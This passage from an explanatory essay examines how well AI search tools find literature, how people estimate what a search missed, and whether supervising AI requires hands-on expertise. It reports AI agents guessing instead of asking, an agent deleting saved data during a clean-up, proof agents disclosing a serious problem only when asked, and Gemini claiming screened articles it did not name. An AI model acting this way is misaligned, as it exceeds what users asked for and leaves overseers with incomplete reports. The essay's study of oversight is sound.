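"Drug" and "incident" each occur in 32 notices, so they are each worth 5 points. "Safety" occurs in 64, so it is worth 4. Another notice reads "Incident forms: fire safety incident, drug store incident, road safety". It scores 28 points: 15 for "incident", 8 for "safety" and 5 for "drug". It now ranks above Notice A, although it mentions neither medication nor errors. Under BM25, the irrelevant notice still scores higher, with 18.4 to Notice A's 13.8.

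A system could prevent this by giving added words less weight than the searcher's own, or by re-ranking the results with embeddings, as Primo Research Assistant does. Tay's argument therefore applies mainly to tools that add a language model to an old ranking formula and change nothing else. The argument also depends on the quality of the synonyms, which Tay judged by inspecting queries rather than by measuring their effect on a large sample.

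A query with too few synonyms, by contrast, misses relevant papers. Tay asked one EBSCO tool for randomised trials on whether free online access increases a paper's citations. It missed an obvious early study that was in the database but didn't use the expected phrase. Some concepts have so many names that it is safest to leave them out of the query, as the searcher in the nursing example did with nurses. Tay doubts that current tools recognise such cases. They are also inconsistent. When Tay repeated a question in Primo Research Assistant, it wrote a different Boolean query about one time in five.

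### The untested skills

The tests cover the expert searcher's six skills very unevenly.

| Skill | How far the tests cover it |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the need | Hardly at all, because researchers supplied the title, criteria or patent claims |
| Choosing sources | Mostly in BrowseComp; the Boolean tests fixed the database |
| Finding the vocabulary | Thoroughly, especially for medicine |
| Writing the syntax | Thoroughly |
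| Revising the search | In agents and BrowseComp; AutoBool and the patent models used results only in training |
| Judging what is missing and when to stop | Agents have to stop somewhere, but nobody scored that decision separately |

The first gap may matter most. In the Dialog experiment, the staff searchers found more of the relevant records when they heard the user explain the problem than when they had only the written question. A health librarian with more than 20 years of experience commented on Tay's blog that unclear questions spoil more searches than badly built queries do. A review team that has written eligibility criteria has already clarified much of what an interview would, and the agent at Evidence Prime started from such criteria.

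The nursing manager first asked for "anything on night shifts". A model could turn that into a PubMed query that finds every paper on night shifts, and the query would get full marks on the kind of test AutoBool passed. But the manager would still have no papers on tired nurses who work 12-hour days.

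## How can a person tell what a search has missed?

A reader sees only the documents that a search returns, so a list can look complete when it omits most of the relevant ones. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked five AI tools to find every article containing the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. An earlier human search had found 102. OpenAI's Codex did best with 42 articles, all of them among the 102, so its precision was 100% and its recall 41%. Someone who read all 42 would have found them all relevant and might well have stopped searching. The STAIRS lawyers similarly believed they had found three quarters of the relevant documents when they had found a fifth.

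Many articles were missed because the agents couldn't get access to them, not because of how the query was worded. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free a year after publication, but its website blocked automated requests from Anthropic's Claude Code, which found none of the 11 there. The same site allowed requests from Codex, which found eight. When one of the researchers signed in through a university library, Codex went from 42 articles to 82 and Claude Code from 15 to 79. A person who sees a list of 15 articles can't tell from it whether the subject has only 15 or a website blocked the agent.

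Errors in what a tool does return are much easier to catch. Al Kalbani and colleagues also gave three tools the full text of the 102 articles and asked for a supporting quotation from each article. A script compared the quotations with the originals, confirming all 201 from Codex and Claude Code and finding altered wording in 7 of the 101 from Google's NotebookLM. No script can do this for missing articles, because it would need a list of them. People can still look for gaps, or estimate their size, in four ways.

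### Reading the query

The easiest check doesn't require any search results. A second person reads the query line by line, as in a PRESS review, and asks whether a relevant document might leave out each concept or word it differently.

Someone checking another person's search has to know the syntax, the database's indexing and how people in the field write. Their knowledge of the field's wording limits the check, because they notice a missing term only if they think of it. A colleague could have approved the STAIRS search for "trap correction" without knowing that the inventor called it the "Roman circle method".

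The reader also needs to see the query. In *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings*, Lagisz, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 100 systematic reviews published in 2022 across many disciplines. Only 37 gave the exact search for every database, and 44 gave no exact search.

### Testing against known documents

A team can also test a query on a reference set, a group of documents it already knows to be relevant. Suppose a team reviewing working hours and medication errors knows of 25 relevant studies. The procedure that Lagisz and colleagues recommend has four main steps:

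1. Gather the set before writing the query, from colleagues, older reviews and reference lists, and avoid the databases the team plans to search.
2. Look the studies up in the database by their identification numbers, joined with OR. Suppose 22 are there. The other three don't count against the query, but they are a reason to search somewhere else as well.
3. Join the query and the set with AND. If this returns 18 records, the query has found 18 of the 22, or 82%.
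4. Use NOT to remove the query's results from the set. This leaves the four studies that the query missed, which the team reads to find out why.

Anyone who can combine two searches can do this arithmetic. It takes more expertise to assemble a set that resembles the whole literature, including papers that are obscure or oddly worded. People tend to remember famous studies, whose terms other authors have adopted, so a set drawn from memory can make a query look better than it is. Lagisz and colleagues say there is no objective way to tell whether a set is representative, and no agreed minimum size. Even if the 22 studies were a random sample of all the relevant ones, the query's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 95%.

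The fourth step creates another problem. If the team adds the missing terms and repeats the test with the same studies, the score will rise towards 100%, partly because the team has fitted the query to those studies. Holding back half of the set until the end avoids this but leaves an even smaller sample.

Review teams rarely report such a test. Lagisz and colleagues found it mentioned in one of their 100 reviews and in one of 100 published review plans from Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous reviews of health research. A lack of expertise can't be the whole explanation, because 78 of the Cochrane plans mentioned an information specialist. Some teams may run the test without saying so, because few reporting checklists ask for it.

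### Comparing independent searches

Two people who search separately can use the overlap between their results to estimate how much they have both missed. Epidemiologists use this calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many cases are missing from a disease register. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* applied it to the searches used in medical reviews.

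Suppose the first searcher finds 60 relevant articles. The second finds 50, of which 30 are also on the first list. The second searcher has therefore found half of the first searcher's articles. If they have also found half of all the relevant articles, the total must be twice 50:

`estimated total = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100`

Together the two have found 80 different articles, so about 20 remain.

The estimate assumes that articles found by one search are no more likely than others to be found by the second. In practice, some articles are easier to find in any search, so the two searches overlap too much and the estimate of what is missing is too low. In the "Spanish plume" test, the five tools together listed 57 of the 102 articles. Nine of the other 45 were in old issues of the journal *Weather*, whose text is online only as scanned images, so a search for the phrase couldn't match it. Comparing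 the tools' lists could not have revealed those nine, however many tools were used.

This check requires two competent searchers who don't share a strategy, and someone to judge both sets of results by the same standard. It takes twice as much work as a single search, but the second search also finds documents that the first missed, as the Dialog experiment showed.

### Sampling what the search discarded

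Lawyers in discovery have the whole collection, so they can check the documents a search left out. In an elusion test, they read a random sample of those documents and count the relevant ones.

Suppose a search of 100,000 documents keeps 1,000 and discards 99,000. Reviewers find that 800 of the 1,000 are relevant, so precision is 80%. They then read a random sample of 1,000 discards and find 5 relevant ones.

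- Relevant share of the discards: 5 / 1,000 = 0.5%
- Estimated relevant documents missed: 0.5% × 99,000 = 495
- Estimated relevant documents in total: 800 + 495 = 1,295
- Estimated recall: 800 / 1,295 = 62%

A search can miss more than a third of the relevant documents even when only one in 200 of the documents it discards is relevant, if the discard pile is large enough.

The estimate is also very uncertain, because each relevant document in the sample stands for 99 in the pile. If the reviewers had happened to draw two instead of five, they would have put recall at 80%. With eight, they would have put it at 50%. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of values that fit the sample reasonably well:

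| | Relevant share of discards | Documents missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest missed | 0.16% | About 160 | 83% |
| Best estimate | 0.5% | 495 | 62% |
| Most missed | 1.16% | About 1,150 | 41% |

The reviewers therefore can't tell whether the search found most of the relevant documents or fewer than half. If they read four times as many discards and the same share turned out to be relevant, the range for recall would narrow only to between 51% and 73%. Even if they sampled 1,000 and found no relevant documents, they could conclude only that recall was probably above 73%.

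The range of possible recall is narrower when the search has found many more relevant documents than it could have missed. *There is no one size fits all sample size*, from ACEDS, an association of discovery specialists, gives an example in which 3 of 1,078 documents sampled from the search's discards are relevant. That implies the search missed 60 to 810 relevant documents and had a recall of 83% to 99%.

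The calculation also assumes that the reviewers' earlier decisions were correct. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only unreviewed documents can overestimate recall, and recommends sampling the reviewed documents too. A relevant document that a reviewer wrongly rejected is also a miss, but a sample of unreviewed documents can't include it.

A patent dispute between the companies Deal Genius and O2COOL shows how easily people misread these tests. Deal Genius had searched its emails for documents that O2COOL wanted. As Oard and colleagues point out, the side requesting documents doesn't know what the other side's collection contains, so O2COOL had to rely on Deal Genius to sample the documents it had discarded. Deal Genius read 2,397 of them and found two that were relevant, a rate of 0.08%. Philip Favro, a lawyer the court had appointed to settle such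 disputes, applied that rate to all 662,502 discarded documents in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*. He estimated that about 530 relevant ones remained, but the sample is compatible with anything from about 70 to 2,000.

O2COOL then proposed a new query that combined "neck" and "fan" with two people's surnames. It found 28 documents, all relevant. Because none of these had been in the sample, Favro questioned whether the elusion test was reliable. But the sample covered only 0.4% of the discards, so it had only about a one in nine chance of including any of the 28. The new documents were consistent with the estimate of 530. Favro had better reason to refuse to treat the low rate as proof of a good search, and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of one more query. The order mentions 2% as an example of a rate that two parties might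 agree to accept. With this many discards, 2% would be more than 13,000 relevant documents.

Reviewers don't have to write queries to run an elusion test, but they must be able to draw a random sample, recognise a relevant document and interpret a small count. They also need access to the documents the search rejected. A medical reviewer could in principle sample everything in PubMed that a query rejected, but almost any sample small enough to review would contain nothing relevant. With O2COOL's query, the sample indicated roughly how much was missing, but somebody who knew which names mattered had to find it.

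### What AI search hides

Boolean databases provide an exact hit count because it takes almost no computation. They keep an index that lists the documents containing each word. To count the matches for three words joined by AND, the computer only has to compare three lists, as Tay (2025) explains in *The Case of the Vanishing Hit Count*. An embedding search has no natural boundary between a match and a non-match. A provider could count all the documents with a similarity above 0.8, but that threshold is arbitrary, and comparing a query with 200 million papers would be slow and expensive. Many tools instead fetch a fixed number of the nearest documents. In Tay's comparison, Elicit showed 8 results and SciSpace showed 100, whatever the question.

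In the nursing example, the searcher could tell from a count of 14 that something was wrong, which isn't possible when the count is always 100. Google's count was only ever approximate, and in May 2024 Google moved it off the main results page and behind a "Tools" button, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Number Of Search Results Dropped Google Search Results Page (Hidden Under Tools)* (2024).

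Tools that search in many steps often give a number, but it may only be a count of the papers the model judged relevant before it stopped. In the "Spanish plume" test, Gemini reported that 35 articles had passed its screening but named only 16, so nobody could check the other 19. Undermind, an academic search tool, estimates how complete its search is. In Tay's example the estimate was 66%, which is a good reason to let the search continue. The estimate doesn't account for papers outside the collection that Undermind searches.

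Some tools still show a query that a person can read. In *The reproducibility and interpretability of academic Ai search engines*, Tay found that Web of Science Research Assistant displayed the Boolean query its model had written. Running that query in the ordinary database produced the same top eight results in the same order, so a librarian could check it like any other. Scopus AI also displayed a query, but it merged that query's results with those of an embedding search, so the query accounted for only part of the list.

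Repeating a question may also produce a different search. In Tay's informal tests, the Web of Science tool generated a different query about one time in five, and Scopus AI did so about half the time.

Larger tests compare the sources that two runs return. The usual measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of shared sources by the number of distinct sources across both lists. Two lists of ten with eight in common contain 12 distinct sources, so they score 8/12, or 0.67. Grossman, Smith and colleagues ran 100 queries twice on three Google services for *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026). *Don't Measure Once* (2026) compared runs within 24 hours of each other on ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Google's AI Mode. *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision* (2026) compared two trials of several research tools. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*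 (2026) gave the same prompt ten times to a system that writes long reports from many searches.

| System | Similarity of sources between runs | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Google results | 0.78 | Grossman and colleagues |
| Google AI Overviews | 0.66 | Grossman and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | Grossman and colleagues |
| Four AI search engines, averages | 0.32–0.43 | *Don't Measure Once* |
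| Consensus | 0.28 | *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision* |
| ChatGPT | 0.25 | *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision* |
| You.com | 0.18 | *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision* |
| Perplexity | 0.12 | *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision* |
| One deep research system, median | Just over 0.01 | *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* |

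The tests used different questions, so the table doesn't rank the products. The deep research reports cited about 79 pages each, and at that level of similarity a typical pair had one or two pages in common. That result comes from a single prompt, though, and stability can vary a good deal between questions. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) ran the same queries twice through an academic tool. For one query, 21 of the first report's 22 references reappeared in the second, but for another, only 13 of 38 did.

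*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared successive overviews for the same query on different dates and found that they cited exactly the same pages in only 0.24% of cases. This is a strict standard, since a single changed link counts as a difference, and some of the pages may have changed between those dates.

Trivial edits to a query also change the results. Grossman and colleagues made edits such as replacing "what is" with "what's" or adding a question mark. On a measure that gives more weight to the top results, the similarity of AI Overviews' sources fell from 0.69 for identical queries to 0.49 for edited ones. For ordinary Google results, it fell from 0.86 to 0.74.

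When a repeated search returns a different list, the new list isn't necessarily worse, since many pages may answer a question equally well. A Boolean query that always returns the same list also always misses the same documents. But if the results can't be reproduced, a second person can't easily work out why a document was absent or whether changing the question helped. Users can benefit somewhat from the variation by running a question several times and merging the lists, although the runs share a model, an index and the same blocked websites, so they can return similar lists that all miss the same documents.

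### Reference sets inherit old mistakes

Researchers who test machine searches also need reference sets, which they usually take from earlier human searches, as in the AutoBool and Japanese patent tests. In such a test, finding something relevant that the humans missed does not raise a machine's score.

Suppose a review includes 100 studies, but the reviewers overlooked another 30. A machine finds 95 of the 100 and all of the other 30. If the reviewers' list is used as the standard, the machine has 95% recall and the reviewers have 100%. The 30 extra studies also count as irrelevant, which lowers the machine's precision. Measured against all 130 studies, the machine's recall is 96% and the reviewers' is 77%.

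The same test can also overstate a model's recall. A model that learned its vocabulary from published searches may miss the same 30 studies that the reviewers missed. It would still score 95%, although its true recall would be 95 out of 130, or 73%.

Kawano and colleagues allowed for part of this problem in their patent test. They treated patents the searchers hadn't cited as unlabelled rather than irrelevant, so they didn't calculate precision. They also described the experts' searches as a record of practice, not the best result anyone could achieve.

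The "Spanish plume" test is less vulnerable, because whether an article contains a phrase is a matter of fact. None of the five tools listed an article beyond the 102, which is some evidence that the human search was nearly complete. However, few research questions depend on a single phrase.

Reference sets also become outdated. Authors adopt new terms and indexers add new headings, so a query that finds every relevant study from 2015 may miss many from 2026. A newer model's training data may also include an old review and its list of studies. Someone therefore has to keep building new sets.

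One alternative is to have every system search the same collection. *Sage* (2026) provides 1,200 queries over 200,000 scientific papers, and researchers can rerun the test. Differences in access don't affect the results, so the test can't detect a tool that fails to get into a publisher's website. Somebody still has to decide which papers are relevant.

Another way to check is to pool the results of many searches. Sampson, Zhang and colleagues (2006), in *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard*, tested search filters on the studies included in 105 Cochrane reviews instead of looking through journals by hand. One team's oversights matter less in a pool this large, but studies can still be missing if they use wording that every team overlooked.

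Researchers could also ask experts to judge the additional documents a machine finds, without telling them which search produced each one, and add the relevant ones to the set. If they also sampled near misses, as Blair and Maron did for STAIRS, they would come closer to measuring true recall. This option takes the most work, because the experts have to read more documents for each new system.

### Do people check?

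Most people who use AI search have no reference set and can't sample what the search discarded. They can open the sources, but the evidence suggests they seldom do. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it had none. They clicked on a link in the summary in only 1% of visits. The study was observational, and Google tends to show summaries for questions that a short answer might settle, so people may have clicked less on those pages even without a summary.

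Checking for what a search has missed matters more as AI summaries spread. According to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), Google's AI Overviews expanded from 7 countries in 2024 to 229 countries and territories in 2025. Grossman and colleagues got an overview for 51.5% of a representative set of real queries. An overview cited about nine sources on average but showed only three until the user asked for more.

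Opening the sources catches some errors. Before a boxing match in December 2025, Grossman and colleagues asked Google who had won, and the overview named Jake Paul. Anyone who opened its links could have spotted the mistake, because only one of the several sources, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said that Paul had won. But opening links doesn't reveal a relevant study that the overview left out. In *When Search Starts Answering*, an opinion piece for librarians, Kong considers such partial answers a greater risk than obvious mistakes because the gaps become "much harder to notice".

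Controlled experiments suggest that people rely on AI answers even when the answers are wrong. In a study published in 2025, Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues at Microsoft Research asked people to compare cars using either ordinary search or a tool based on a language model, assigned at random. People with the AI tool finished faster and were about as accurate on routine questions. But when the tool gave wrong information, they often accepted it and did worse than people using ordinary search. Highlighting the less certain parts of an answer helped them notice the errors.

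Searching may also make people overconfident about what they know. The psychologists Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported nine experiments on this in 2015. People who had looked up explanations online, such as how a zip works, then rated their ability to explain unrelated topics more highly than people who hadn't searched. They seemed to mistake access to information for knowledge of their own. Someone who feels well informed has less reason to suspect a gap, but neither these experiments nor the Pew and Microsoft studies tested whether people stopped searching too soon.

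## Does supervising AI require people who can do the work?

People can supervise some kinds of work that they couldn't do themselves. A lawyer, for example, can recognise a relevant document without being able to write the query that found it. The argument that this won't be enough for AI has four steps:

1. An AI system that infers intent makes choices that nobody asked for, and a supervisor has to notice the ones that matter.
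2. People notice such choices mainly because they have experience of the task.
3. Once the system does the task, people get less of that experience.
4. Supervision therefore gets weaker as people hand over more work.

There is strong evidence that AI systems make choices nobody asked for. There is fair evidence that newcomers learn less when AI does the work for them, but much less evidence that trained people lose skills they already have. Whether a supervisor needs experience doing the task depends on the kind of mistake the AI makes.

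### Guessing instead of asking

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people tend to omit what seems obvious to them, even when a request has several reasonable readings. The nursing manager who asked for "anything on night shifts" did this, and the librarian responded with questions. An AI assistant can also ask questions, or it can guess what the person meant.

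OpenAI's published rules for its models, quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), say the assistant should usually "take a stab at fulfilling the request" and mention what further information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong guess would be too serious or the request is too unclear. Guessing is reasonable for a quick question, as long as the user can see what the assistant assumed.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also mislabelled many clear questions. When given the questions to answer, no model asked for clarification more than about 5% of the time. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even less.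 AI search tools also supply retrieved text, so they may have the same effect. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were already old when the study appeared.

Newer models also failed to ask about missing details in a harder test. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary details from each of 300 programming and database tasks. The models worked as agents, which explore files and run code over many steps, and could question a simulated colleague at any point. The table shows how often they succeeded within three attempts.

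| Model | Database tasks, all details given | Database tasks, had to ask | Programming tasks, all details given | Programming tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |

The agents asked about 14% to 61% of the missing details in the database tasks and 24% to 36% in the programming tasks. Success fell further than this because an agent needed every detail to pass. An agent with an independent 60% chance of asking about each of four details would ask about all four only 13% of the time. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could hardly ever pass without asking, so the test shows how agents handle missing details but not how often details are missing.

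Agents do much better when their instructions tell them to ask clarifying questions. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent had to question a simulated client before writing any code, then finish the job alone. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without asking anything, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, completing 67% after asking questions. The simulated client always replied, and a second model checked each reply for accuracy, so agents may learn less from real clients.

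Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in ordinary use, Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not have asked at the right moments.

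People also guess what unclear instructions mean. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people following building instructions rarely asked what an ambiguous phrase such as "the same thing" meant, whereas a language model did ask. One builder went ahead without asking and then discovered how much work it involved. Someone who delegates the work to an AI agent may not discover this, because they may see only the finished work.

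### Choices that leave no obvious trace

A program can pass all its tests and still do something its owner didn't want. To create such cases, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, changed five documented behaviours in each of a set of software projects without causing any existing test to fail. In one example, a program that should have accepted only exact answers also accepted answers with a similar meaning. Similarly, a search tool that treats "long shifts" as "night shifts" appears to work but returns results for a different question.

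The researchers also collected real programming sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. They gave eight AI models the record up to that point and asked them to pick out decisions the user should check. With the original record, the models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1 for identifying the decision. These scores don't measure how well a person would do, but a person would also need a long time to read such records.

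Experts have also had difficulty supervising AI. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how specialists used agents to write mathematical proofs about an operating system. The agents made more assumptions about the goal and the software's intended behavior than the specialists could feasibly review. Sometimes an agent found a serious problem but reported it only when asked.

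### Does noticing take experience?

The searcher in the nursing example distrusted a result of 14 articles, which someone with no experience of medical databases might have accepted. Doubting the result took a sense of how much people had written on the subject, not a good memory for Dialog's commands.

But experienced people don't notice every omission. The STAIRS lawyers knew their case well and still overestimated how much of the relevant material they had found, and frequent practice made no clear difference among the Dialog searchers. Even an excellent searcher would have needed Blair and Maron's sampling to learn how much the STAIRS searches had missed.

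Data on programming also suggest that knowing the subject matters more than being able to do the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it. A model rated each user's expertise in the task at hand, so an accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by specifying the right bookkeeping rules and catching a case the program handled wrongly.

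Sessions with novices met Anthropic's strictest definition of success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of those with novices and 15% of those with experts met it. Occupation made less difference. People in software jobs succeeded in 30% of sessions, and everyone else in 26%.

These results are weaker evidence about supervision than they appear. Models rated both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, and a session that goes well may make its user look more expert. A session also counted as successful only if there was evidence such as passing tests, a saved change to the project or a satisfied user, and a program with a hidden fault could meet that standard. The data show that people who understand a task get more out of an agent, but they don't show that these people notice when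 the agent makes choices they didn't ask for.

Experience with the tool also changes how people supervise it. In Anthropic's earlier analysis, new users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users seem to have moved from checking every step to stepping in when something looked wrong. They may also have been attempting harder tasks, where more goes wrong.

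### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

The classic account of how supervisors lose experience is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about factories and aircraft. Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the system and take over when it fails. Both jobs take skills that the operator used to practise by running the plant.

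Taking over requires a feel for the process. Experienced operators can move a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct repeatedly. A once-skilled operator who has spent years watching a screen may have become inexperienced again. Operators also take over only when something is wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge thought classroom teaching would be a poor substitute for practice.

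Watching is also difficult. Earlier experiments had shown that even motivated people can't watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour and stay alert. An alarm can help, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, even an alert operator can't check those decisions one by one. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote. At most, the operator can judge whether the overall result seems acceptable.

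Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of operators would never have run a plant by hand. Most people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had done so. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice.

The paper is a short argument based on earlier research and has no measurements of how quickly operators lost their skills. Its point about generations fits search well, since Tay and the experienced health librarians who now find faults in AI search tools learned to search without such tools. Its point about taking over fits less well, because nobody has to take over a literature search within seconds, and a librarian who has forgotten a command has time to look it up.

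### Do trained people lose their skills?

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that could turn into cancer, such as adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They looked only at procedures done without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning.

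If AI caused the whole drop, about one in five of the procedures that would have found an adenoma no longer did. But the study had no comparison group, so differences between the patients in the two periods or seasonal variation in detection may have contributed to the drop. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was also wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A later study in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

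| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from before to after in either group. But the result for the experienced doctors is statistically compatible with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so the study can't rule out a moderate loss. AI barely changed what the experienced doctors found while they used it, so they may not have come to rely on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden any harm, and three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

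A small Polish study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found that doctors who had used AI in their initial training later did better without it than those who had trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. Together, the colonoscopy studies show that skill loss is possible but not that it is usual.

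### Do newcomers learn less?

The evidence on learning is stronger because some researchers randomly assigned people to use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library new to them. Half had access to an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

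The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The gap was widest on debugging, the part of the quiz closest to supervision because it involves working out whether and why code is wrong. The quiz had no questions on writing code, because the researchers wanted to limit the effect of syntax errors on the scores. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

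Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and identified six ways in which people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then worked to understand it | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code with explanations | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
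| Relied on it more as the tasks went on | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 24% | 31 minutes |

The first row suggests that people can learn to check code they didn't write. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who wanted to learn may have used it differently. Each group also had only a handful of people. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so the trial can't show whether the gap would have lasted.

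Other trials suggest that the effect depends on who does the practising. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises one with about 1,000 school pupils. Access to a GPT-4 tutor raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their scores by 17% in a later exam without AI. In another, 968 people practised empathic communication while AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a large gain.

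Assisted work can also hide a lack of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so AI didn't necessarily cause the difference. But people consistently did better with AI than alone, so a manager who sees only assisted work could easily misjudge who can check it.

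These findings fit the history of search, in which far more people never learned the skill than are known to have forgotten it. If the same thing happens with AI, supervision may get worse when the people who once did the work by hand retire, and not necessarily in the first few years.

### Can people judge work they can't do?

Judging a result is often easier than producing one. The lawyers who labelled documents for technology-assisted review did not need Boolean logic, and the answers to BrowseComp questions are hard to find but easy to check. If a supervisor only has to recognise a good result, losing the ability to produce one may not matter much.

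That requires a result that competent people would recognise as good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with AI safety research proposals written by a model. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The study measured how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the scores of others who had not taken part in the same discussion. Random choices would match half the time.

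Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time on preferences they were strongly confident in. They agreed 77% of the time on the 92 pairs in the final test, whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of these pairs.

Some of the early disagreement came from misreading a proposal, which discussion can correct. Other disagreements were about whether a technique would work. Many of the proposals answered the same question and came from the same model, so they may have been hard to tell apart. Even so, one expert's first opinion barely predicted another's, though they were judging work in their own field. Agreement doesn't prove that they were right, either. A supervisor who can't do this kind of research would have even less basis for judging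 it.

Checking may also be a separate skill that people can learn directly. Reviewers who run an elusion test, for example, don't have to write queries. In the Trio trial, the people who studied generated code scored well without writing all of it. But they were already programmers, most with at least seven years of experience, so their results don't show that someone could learn to check code without ever having written any.

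AI can do part of the checking. The language models in Klerings's summary found most of the errors that researchers had planted in search strategies. Agents were worse at noticing their own mistakes in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which gave coding agents chains of 20 requests from the histories of real projects. The agents could complete most of the requests individually but only about half of the chains, because they built later work on mistakes they had not noticed. Agents asked to review work could barely tell correct work from incorrect work. A single outside message saying "that's wrong" recovered part of the loss, but starting again without that message did not. A supervisor can therefore help without knowing how to fix a mistake, but has to know that there is one.

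Society may not need many people with the skill. A few specialists write and review the searches behind medical guidelines, and millions of patients benefit without knowing what a Boolean query is. Those specialists have kept their skill because journals, employers and patent offices require or pay for it. But they check a limited number of written search strategies. Anthropic's study of expertise covered about 235,000 users of just one product, and no small group could review everything those users' agents did. A small group could test the systems and examine samples of their work, if users and companies allowed access. It would also have to give newcomers enough practice to replace its own members.

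### Where search is a poor analogy

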